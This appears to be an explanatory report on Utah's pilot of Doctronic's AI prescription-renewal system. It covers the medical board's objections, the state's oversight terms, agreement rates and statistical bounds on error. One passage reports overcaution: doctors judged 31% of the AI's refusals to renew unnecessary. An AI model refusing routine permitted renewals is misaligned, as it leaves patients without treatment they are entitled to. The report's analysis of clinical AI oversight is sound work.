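The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The signatories argued that every renewal requires a new clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may remain on outdated treatment for months or years.

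The state refused the next day. According to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the program already met the standard of care. The state promised to move to the second stage only after the system had shown consistent safety in the first. It also said that the board's role is advisory, while the AI office can modify or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks.

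The doctors' approval weakens the case for an immediate suspension, because a doctor who notices a bad renewal can stop it. But it protects patients only from mistakes the doctor can see. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who found no public evidence that the system has access to patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes. If a patient's kidneys have deteriorated and the reviewing doctor hasn't seen the test result, both the doctor and the AI may approve an unsafe renewal. The American College of Physicians similarly objected that agreement rates alone don't establish that a system is safe to use independently.

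Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the program. The board had less authority than its expertise might suggest. The state has since set up a joint working group with the medical board.

Two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed tighter conditions for particular medicines. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the system would have to ask about bleeding and recent surgery, and refer the patient to a doctor if any answer raised concern. Patients on these medicines would also need a doctor's visit after about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. These proposals fit poorly with the memo's defense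 of the list, which was partly that it excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The agreement allows the state or the company to end the pilot at any time and for any reason. It doesn't specify an error rate that would return the system to an earlier stage, so any step down depends on officials' judgment. Nolla's newer agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is stricter in some ways. It bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm, a problem noted in the memo with Doctronic's terms. But changing Nolla's safety protocol requires the signature of every party, including the company.

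#### What the reviews have found

Utah reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that the company rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and its doctors as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first wanted more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. At least one of the doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Even that rate would fall short of Legion's pass mark, although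 the two pilots may measure agreement differently.

The AI was also sometimes too cautious. Doctors considered 31% of its decisions not to renew a prescription unnecessary. Doctronic's co-founder suggested that the company could adjust the system to approve more. The earlier reviews would then be weaker evidence, because the system would approve cases it had previously referred to doctors.

Journalists obtained later data, which Nonalgorithmic summarised. Between January and September, Doctronic received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, two doctors disagreed with the AI over safety. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up at least 2.2% of them. The first stage therefore didn't produce the clean record that would support a bound of 1.2%. The completed renewals may also come from far fewer than 600 patients, since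 the company reports that many people return for a second or third medicine. Several renewals for one patient provide less independent evidence than the same number for different patients.

Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first stage, with doctors approving every renewal. In July, the company had expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In November, Nonalgorithmic reported that the state had only just begun reviewing the company's results, using ten volunteer clinicians.

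The rules for the second stage may need clarifying before it begins. The agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If doctors found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.3% after reviewing all 1,000, but about 3% after reviewing only 100. The 3% bound is weaker than the one an error-free first stage would have given.
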